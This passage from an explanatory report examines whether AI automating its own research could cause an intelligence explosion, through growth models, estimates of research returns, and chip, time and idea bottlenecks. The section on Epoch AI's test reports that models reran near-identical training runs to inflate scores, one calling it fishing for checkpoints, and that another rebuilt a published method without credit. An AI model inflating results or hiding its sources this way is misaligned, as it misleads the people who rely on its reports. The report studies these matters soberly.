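Growth is still extremely fast. In the long run, log A grows by a factor of r in each period of length D. With r = 1.386 and a three-month delay, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, if A had reached a thousand times its starting value, it would reach about a million times its starting value 6.4 months later, and about a trillion times after another 6.4 months.

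But the delayed model takes time to get there. If A was flat for the three months before the start, it reaches only about 4.8 times its starting value after a year, compared with 26 times without the delay and 6.3 times for the plain exponential. Without the delay, the third doubling already takes less than three months. So if feedback takes three months, the hyperbolic formula becomes inaccurate within the first year, well before its blow-up date.

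The theorem requires all the feedback to pass through the delay. It does not cover a workforce that can use some improvements immediately, for example by changing its own scaffold, or a delay that keeps shrinking. Ord points out that a blow-up becomes possible again if the delay falls towards zero fast enough.

### What a blow-up in a model means

These models stop describing anything real at the point where they reach infinity. Chan and his colleagues treat infinity this way, according to Li and colleagues, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. Economic models need the same caution. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI took over all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors. The simulation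 produced a singularity within six years. Technology will not be infinite by then, but the result is a reason to think that growth could become very fast under those assumptions.

Exponential models have limits too. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until food or space runs short, then level off. The standard equation for this S-curve is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When A is 1 percent of K, the second term reduces growth by only 1 percent, so the curve looks exponential. When A reaches half of K, growth is half the exponential rate. Ord suggests that a similar term could end hyperbolic growth. The resulting S-curve could follow the hyperbola closely for a long way before flattening.

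The ceiling could still be far above today's level. If growth followed the worked example almost all the way to the ceiling, A would reach a ceiling of a thousand times its starting value after 15.5 months, or a billion times after 16.6 months. The blow-up date would then be a fair guide to when growth had to level off, but not to the level it would reach. Ord also warns against assuming that the process would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence. The best possible computer chips or neural networks might fall far short of those limits, and progress could stall before producing them.

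A few measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system fails on 10 percent of its tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20 after five months, to 100 after nine, and to infinity after ten, when the system stops failing. Over the same ten months, its success rate rises steadily from 90 to 100 percent. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from the choice of measurement and disappears under a better one. He warns that METR's measure of the longest task that AI can complete could also become infinite if a system were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even though that system might still lack abilities that people have.

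Switching to a logarithmic scale does not remove a singularity, because if A goes to infinity on some date, log A does so on the same date. Some changes of scale can therefore make a claim that A is accelerating false while a claim that it goes to infinity stays true.

Ord describes a path he finds plausible, in which the growth rate rises for a time but there is no singularity. AI capability first grows exponentially, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time cannot fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, until capability levels off near its ceiling. A hyperbola might fit the second stage well, but extrapolating it would predict a date for a singularity that would not occur.

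AI progress could still be dangerous without a mathematical singularity. Ord notes that if automation made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace, though the shape of the curve would be unchanged. A quantity that used to double every 4.5 months would double about every two weeks and grow roughly 100-million-fold in a year. That would fit GovAI's description of an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

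## How could AI progress feed on itself?

Recursive self-improvement is possible in principle because people build AI systems by doing intellectual work, such as writing code and interpreting experiments, which AI may be able to do too. Whether the process would keep accelerating or fade after one boost depends on a premise that the earliest version of the argument left out.

### From Good's machine to Chalmers's AI++

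Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Since people would have designed that machine, it could presumably design one better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Only the first improvement follows from this. Ord points out that Good took repetition for granted, with each machine building a still better one. Even repeated improvement does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, that successor designs one 5 percent better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine builds a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite Good as someone who treated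 the automation of AI research as sufficient for a self-sustaining acceleration. They reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of some other input.

In 2010, Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop intervenes.

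Getting from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers called an extendible method, one people can improve to get more intelligent results. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend the method to produce superhuman children. Training software is a better candidate, because developers can use more data, more computing power or a better algorithm.

Chalmers relied on a proportionality thesis to get from AI+ to AI++. Under this thesis, increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the twenty-fifth successor is almost eleven times as intelligent as the first machine. The thesis assumes that the improvements do not shrink from one machine to the next. Whether it is true depends on how hard the next improvement is to find, which cannot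 be determined from the definition of intelligence.

### Solomonoff's model of 1985

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already built a mathematical model of a similar loop in 1985. As Ord describes the model, AI takes over the research that makes computers exponentially faster. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of the digital researchers, who finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, as in Chalmers's later speed explosion.

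Solomonoff's conclusion holds only if AI does all the research, faster computers reach the digital researchers immediately, and every doubling takes the same amount of work. Ord objects that chip research has needed more and more labour and capital to keep up its pace.

Now suppose each doubling takes k times as much work as the one before. Researchers who are twice as fast then need k/2 times as long for each doubling as they did for the last one. If k is 1.5, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the series ends after eight years instead of four. If k is 2, every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If k is 3, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, so progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

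### The research production function

Modern models express the same contest between faster research and harder problems in an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

A is software quality, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The labour exponent λ is at most 1 in Jones's theory, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.62 times as fast. The difficulty exponent β is above 0 because people tend to find the easy ideas first.

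Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as software quality, A, rises. If β is 1, for example, the rate halves each time A doubles. Progress has stayed exponential because the number of human researchers has grown.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then L = CA, where C is the computing power, or "compute", that runs the AI researchers, and A is the number of researchers that each unit of compute supports. Substituting this into the equation gives

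dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation with ε = λ − β. When A doubles, so does the workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ. Harder problems divide the growth rate by 2^β. Each doubling therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which is above 1 only if λ exceeds β, meaning the returns ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling raises the growth rate by 23 percent. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1.2, each doubling lowers it by 24 percent, so software keeps improving but ever more slowly. Solomonoff's loop is the case where λ = 1 and β = 0. The k in the modified version is 2^β.

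The same equation applies to Good's argument. Full automation makes research labour grow with A, but progress accelerates only if this extra labour outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

### More researchers or better ones?

In this model, when A doubles, a company can run two million copies of an AI researcher instead of one million, but the copies are no smarter than before. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", and says we still lack a model of an actual intelligence explosion. He regards the labour version as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

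The workforce of AI researchers could be very large from the start. GovAI estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If a day's work takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. If it could take ten times more or ten times fewer, the range is 2 million to 200 million. These figures apply only if expert-level AI researchers need about as much computing power to run as today's systems.

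If a company with 2,000 human researchers suddenly had 20 million, the equation with λ = 0.7 implies that its progress would be about 630 times as fast. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) calls this kind of result implausible. Economists developed the equation for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how much research can go on in parallel. But some discoveries have to come in sequence, and experiments take time to run.

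An increase in the quality of AI researchers is harder to model than an increase in their number. If A measures how efficiently developers use compute in training, a higher A gives them a more capable system rather than more systems. GovAI assumes that the effective number of researchers, and therefore labour, still rises in proportion to A, but admits that this is questionable. Many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case the model understates the feedback. Ho and Whitfill similarly say that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little. But they add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would make the feedback weaker. The proportionality that Chalmers assumed is therefore still an assumption in the modern model.

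### Three loops

AI could improve more than software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops. They call their numerical estimates very rough.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
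|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | research at AI companies | about three months to train a new system | 50 percent | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | research at chip companies and their suppliers | many months to adopt designs and print chips | 65 percent | a millionfold |
| Chip production | mining, building factories and running them | years to build a factory | 80 percent | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

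The software loop is the fastest because everything in it happens on computers. AI companies have access to their own data and working methods, so they will probably automate software research first. Some improvements, such as better fine-tuning of an existing model, take much less than three months.

Chip research is also mostly mental work, but its experiments happen in the physical world, and specialists pass on much of their knowledge without writing it down. A new design has little effect until factories have made enough chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that factories take about a year to make as many chips as are already in use. The chip production loop would require robots to do a wide range of physical jobs, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

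They consider the slowest loop the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build robots twice as fast, as long as there are enough raw materials, and better robot designs would speed this up further. In chip technology, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, which corresponds to a k of only about 1.15 in the modified Solomonoff model. Those inputs include money and equipment as well as thought, so increasing thought alone would achieve less.

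Loops that are too weak to sustain themselves can also sustain one another. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips raises that technology's own rate of progress by 0.6 percent and the other's by 0.5 percent. Neither loop is strong enough alone, because a 1 percent improvement raises its own rate of progress by less than 1 percent. But if both technologies improve by 1 percent, both rates rise by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues proved a general version of this condition for any number of linked technologies. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on that work, say the condition also covers loops that run through the economy, in which better AI raises output, which pays for more chips and generates more data. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and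 at 90 percent for all three loops. These estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

AI progress can also feed on itself across rival companies. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that spread between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single organisation is.

### Estimating r from history

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r use data from when people did the work. In the research equation, progress continues at a steady exponential rate only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, explains that r then equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if software efficiency triples each year while research input doubles, r is ln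 3/ln 2, or about 1.6.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the pace of software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than the workforce grew, which puts r above 1. They named two main obstacles, a fixed supply of compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new system, but thought developers could plausibly work around both.

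Davidson and Thomas Houlden later adjusted the estimate, partly to include kinds of AI progress other than efficiency. They arrived at an r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, according to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill. After automation, software progress would fade quickly at the low end of that range and accelerate sharply at the high end.

Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research input in three fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold, but the intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, span it.

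Counting papers misses ideas that come from elsewhere, such as the residual connections used in language models, which owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. They estimated yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, of 0.85 for staff, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for software efficiency. If compute counts for two thirds of research input and staff for one third, input grew at 1.15 and r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so the true r may be higher.

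Both methods share a weakness in how they measure output, the rate of software progress. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate and had to assume it was constant, based on evidence they call quite weak. GovAI adds that compute grew rapidly throughout the period. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help mainly in very large training runs, so gains that depended on growing compute may be mistaken for pure software progress, which would make r look too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low.

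The largest correction is for the compute used in experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if this compute stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, and it accounts for two thirds of research input, all their values of r fall to a third of their original size, well below 1. It is unsettled whether researchers can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting answers from two versions of their model.

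### How λ came to be 1.40

GovAI's values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, are averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas under standard theory the speed would at most double. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic.

A steady trend in research input and a steady trend in software efficiency determine the ratio of λ to β, but not either number separately. A λ of 0.70 and a β of 0.505 would fit the two trends as well as 1.40 and 1.01. Ho and Whitfill used a Bayesian method, which combines data with prior assumptions, so when the data fit such pairs equally well, the estimates depend on the assumptions. They say that the individual exponents "cannot be estimated well" but hope that the ratio can. The estimate of 1.40 for λ therefore does not show that AI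 researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way.

This hardly matters for whether progress accelerates, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between λ and β, but it matters a good deal for how fast progress accelerates, because that depends on the difference between them. GovAI calculates how long progress would take to become ten times as fast, starting from the recent pace of one doubling of software efficiency in 4.5 months. The table repeats the calculation with smaller exponents, keeping r at 1.39.

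| λ | β | λ − β | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 32 |

GovAI's figure of about a year and a half is therefore at the fast end of the range that the same data allow. However, the calculation starts from a cautious assumption that the first doubling after full automation takes the same 4.5 months that human researchers needed, with no immediate boost from millions of AI researchers.

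These estimates are also less independent than their number suggests. GovAI took its exponents from Ho and Whitfill, who used the method from *Estimating Idea Production*. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite the same survey's range of 0.8 to 3.5 alongside Davidson and Houlden's range. The agreement that r is probably above 1 rests mostly on one kind of evidence, a comparison of software trends with headcounts or paper counts.

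### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI now helps its own development enough to sustain an acceleration without further growth in staff or compute. They multiply three numbers: the return to research (which plays the role of r), the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient software. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

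They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and put the third number at 6.5. The remaining number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

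For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of 9 percent per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, although it appears to be getting stronger.

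The conclusion could easily change with different estimates. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in a research note for METR (2026), include one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, which the reported productivity gain would exceed. But if staff were only twice as productive, the gain would be 4 percent per point, below both thresholds. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

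The point at which the loop becomes self-amplifying, if there is one, need not coincide with AGI or full automation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* concludes that this point isn't tied to any particular level of capability and can come before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid without a self-amplifying loop, for example because human researchers are very productive.

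### How much progress would fit into a year?

In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated how many years' worth of AI progress the feedback could produce. They simulated what happens after AI takes over all AI research, with compute held constant. They attributed half of recent AI progress to more compute and half to better software. If so, software would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of overall progress in one year on its own.

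Under GovAI's equation, for example, software efficiency doubles almost eight times in the 12 months before progress becomes ten times as fast. That is about 35 months of software progress at the old pace, or about a year and a half of overall progress by Davidson and Houlden's accounting. The total is much smaller than the tenfold speed suggests because progress reaches that speed only at the end of the year. If progress then stayed at ten times the old pace, the next year would bring ten years of software progress, or five years of overall progress.

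Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate, with wide uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it approached physical limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a trillionfold gain would equal about twelve years of progress at that pace, however quickly it came. They find three outcomes fairly plausible. The software loop may be too weak to accelerate progress on its own, leaving a gradual explosion that depends on chips and factories. It may run quickly through a thousandfold gain, worth about three years of recent progress, and then slow down. Or it may deliver a gain of a millionfold or more within months, worth at least six years of recent progress.

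## Could shortages of chips, time or ideas stop the acceleration?

Even millions of AI researchers might not speed up progress for long, because research also needs chips for experiments, time for training, and good new ideas. AI systems may also lack some of the abilities research requires.

### Chips

AI companies test ideas by training models with and without them, which takes a lot of computing power. If a company had 10,000 times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to use the chips. How much they could still achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute.

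If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like bus drivers and buses. The standard formula, with equal weights on compute K and labour L, is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where F is effective research effort. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(KL). The table starts with K, L and F all equal to 1 and then raises only the labour.

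| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times as much | just under 2 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is 0.5, adding researchers cannot more than double the effort. Effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but that ceiling can be high. If compute had a weight of one tenth instead of a half, effort could rise almost tenfold. A shortage of chips could therefore prevent a lasting acceleration and still allow a large jump.

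Whitfill and Wu conclude that if σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone depends on whether the returns ratio r is above 1, as in the basic model. If σ is below 1, the explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which they find implausible.

They then estimated σ from the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible answers. When they measured compute directly, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its leading models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing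 without extra experiments.

The same purchases can support both answers, depending on whether we measure compute or the number of experiments. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by giving each researcher 50 times as much of it. The company seems very willing to use compute in place of labour, and σ is about 1.7. But suppose its leading models now take 100 times as much compute to train. An experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before, relative to wages, and each researcher can run half as many. Since a tenfold rise in price has only halved the number of experiments, the company apparently finds them hard to replace, and σ is about 0.3.

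The data are too limited to settle which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations. To split compute between research and training, they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the resulting estimate could be "badly wrong". The higher estimate is also fragile, dropping to 1.49 if the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. It is close enough to 1 that the true value could be on either side.

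Defenders of the explosion reply that AI researchers could learn what they need from experiments that use less compute. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicted the full-scale result, a company could run a thousand tests with the compute it would have used for one. GovAI notes that researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, although others may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models. But in the model of Whitfill and Wu, a fixed advantage of this kind does not remove the bottleneck, because AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. More efficient software doesn't remove it either, because it reduces the compute needed for earlier experiments but also makes the leading models more powerful, and researchers need to know what works in those.

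AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. GovAI cites evidence that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. If one experiment in 20 now produces something useful, better selection could produce at most 20 times as many useful results from the same chips.

A shortage of chips is therefore a serious objection to a long explosion, but a much weaker one to a short burst. Better data on how AI companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research would help to settle the question, but Cunningham and colleagues list that division among the biggest unknowns.

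### Time

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to GovAI. If each model must finish training before the next can start, there can be at most four generations a year. For progress to be ten times as fast as before, each generation would have to bring at least two and a half years' worth of improvement at the old pace. A fixed delay also rules out a mathematical singularity, though not extremely fast growth.

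GovAI describes two ways around the delay. Developers can keep improving the same model after its main training run, and they can make training more efficient so that a run takes less time. Efficiency helps only up to a point, because developers must divide any gain between faster training and a more capable model. If training became 16 times as efficient, a 90-day run could shrink to less than six days, but the resulting model would be no better than the old one. Developers could instead train for 90 days with 16 times the effective compute, or for about 22 days with four times the effective compute.

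Safety tests also take time. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). But a company can use a model for its own research before releasing it. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 gave a clear view on whether AI companies would release models capable of AI research. Ten of the 20 expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and four expected a public release.

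A shortage of data or slow experiments can delay AI progress. GovAI expects that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed, because a computer can check the answers immediately. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory and several weeks. AI progress might therefore accelerate in some subjects and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" abilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" abilities that matter to the rest of the economy.

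Nobody has measured how much these delays would slow automated research. They give good reason to doubt that the time needed for an advance would shrink from months to days, but little reason to rule out a drop from years to months.

### Ideas

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes a broader case. It argues that defenders of the hypothesis need strong evidence, because it would be so unusual for growth in intelligence to keep accelerating until machines far surpass people, and that they have not supplied it. One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Moore's law is the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that sustaining it took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

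Those figures show that ideas got harder to find, but not that they would get harder to find fast enough to stop an explosion. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, there were between 21 and 22 doublings in that period, and each took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. A research workforce that doubled with each doubling of transistors would easily keep up. In the simple model of the feedback loop, progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last. But part of the effort behind Moore's law was spending on equipment, which AI researchers could not increase just by thinking. Software may also behave differently from chips, and estimates of r for software are too uncertain to rule out a value below 1.

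GovAI concludes from those estimates that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would probably not prevent an explosion, but admits that the data are limited. It also points out that, even at the current pace of efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers could rise a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

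Thorstad also argued that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs' ratings, for example, rose roughly in a straight line while their computing power grew exponentially. This partly depends on the rating scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. But if each equal step in ability to do useful work takes ten times as much effective compute, even a trillionfold gain in software efficiency would add only twelve steps.

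His demand for evidence of *sustained* growth is harder to answer. The historical data cover periods when people did the research, and r could start above 1 and fall below it later. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the feedback may be strong enough at one time and too weak at another, producing only a spurt of growth. If r stayed above 1 for ten doublings, software would become about a thousand times as efficient before progress began to slow. That might still fall short of the superintelligence that Good and Chalmers expected.

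In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026), a novelist and technology forecaster who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power, argues that AI already helps to improve itself and will progress incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

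Naam refers to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures are less discouraging. They put the gain at 9 percent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against a threshold of about 15 percent, so doubling the strength of the loop would be more than enough. The two estimates may differ over how much AI helps researchers now. If everything else in the model stayed the same, Naam's range would mean that 16 points of progress on the index had made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues themselves doubt the fourfold gain, so the truth may be closer to Naam's figure.

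Both estimates describe the current loop. GovAI replies that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, and that the gap will keep narrowing as AI takes over more of the research. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same. He argues well that no explosion had begun by September 2026, but his argument about what happens if AI can do nearly all of the research is much weaker.

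### Can AI do the research?

If AI did nine tenths of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go at most ten times as fast. To make it a hundred times as fast, AI would also have to do nine tenths of the remaining work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a model of AI research, where better technology increases the research done per unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. These two effects are separate, so a company could have a huge number of AI researchers and still have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks.

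The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole project. It asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

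On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its technique made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proposed a technique that did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, though they wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the numbers. Even if a method is useless, random variation makes the best of ten runs look better than the average run. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. People would have to check such work carefully, so AI would save them less time.

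Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

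In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a less mechanical test. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model differ from the data it was trained on. For each question, the AI agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's work on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one of its papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

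The agents completed all the engineering. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. In the project on personas, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes but used its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

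The two studies seem to disagree about whether AI can carry out ideas because they tested different things. An agent can run an experiment without errors and still fail to make a new method work as well as its inventors did. Both studies found that AI was poor at judging which results to trust and what to try next.

These two studies are strong evidence that the models they tested could not take over AI research in mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about later systems, for several reasons. One study tested a single invention and the other only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team already doubted that runaway self-improvement was imminent, and that the graders knew an AI had written the papers. They also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so its poor score in Epoch AI's test may understate what the company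 can use internally. AI progress may also depend less on open-ended questions than on improving a known score, and AI systems have already beaten human experts at that in some tests.

A result from a single date also shows only a level of ability, not a rate of improvement. Repeating the same test is difficult because later models may learn a public paper in training, as GPT-6 Astra probably did. Researchers then need a new paper, which may be easier or harder. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their task than models would have done a year earlier. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Yet some weaknesses have lasted into newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong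 (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

It is also hard to predict which abilities AI will gain first. Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators to predict their results. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents got past nearly every error they encountered.

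### Where researchers disagree

The 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed that AI could eventually automate AI research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about how large the obstacles to it are.

People at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements to existing methods. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Eleven of the 25 named compute as a possible limit, and five named data. Some thought engineers could solve the shortage of compute, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

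Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that ideas were easy to produce but hard to judge. The later results of Kirgis and colleagues fit that view fairly well, since their agents began with sensible hypotheses and then judged them badly.

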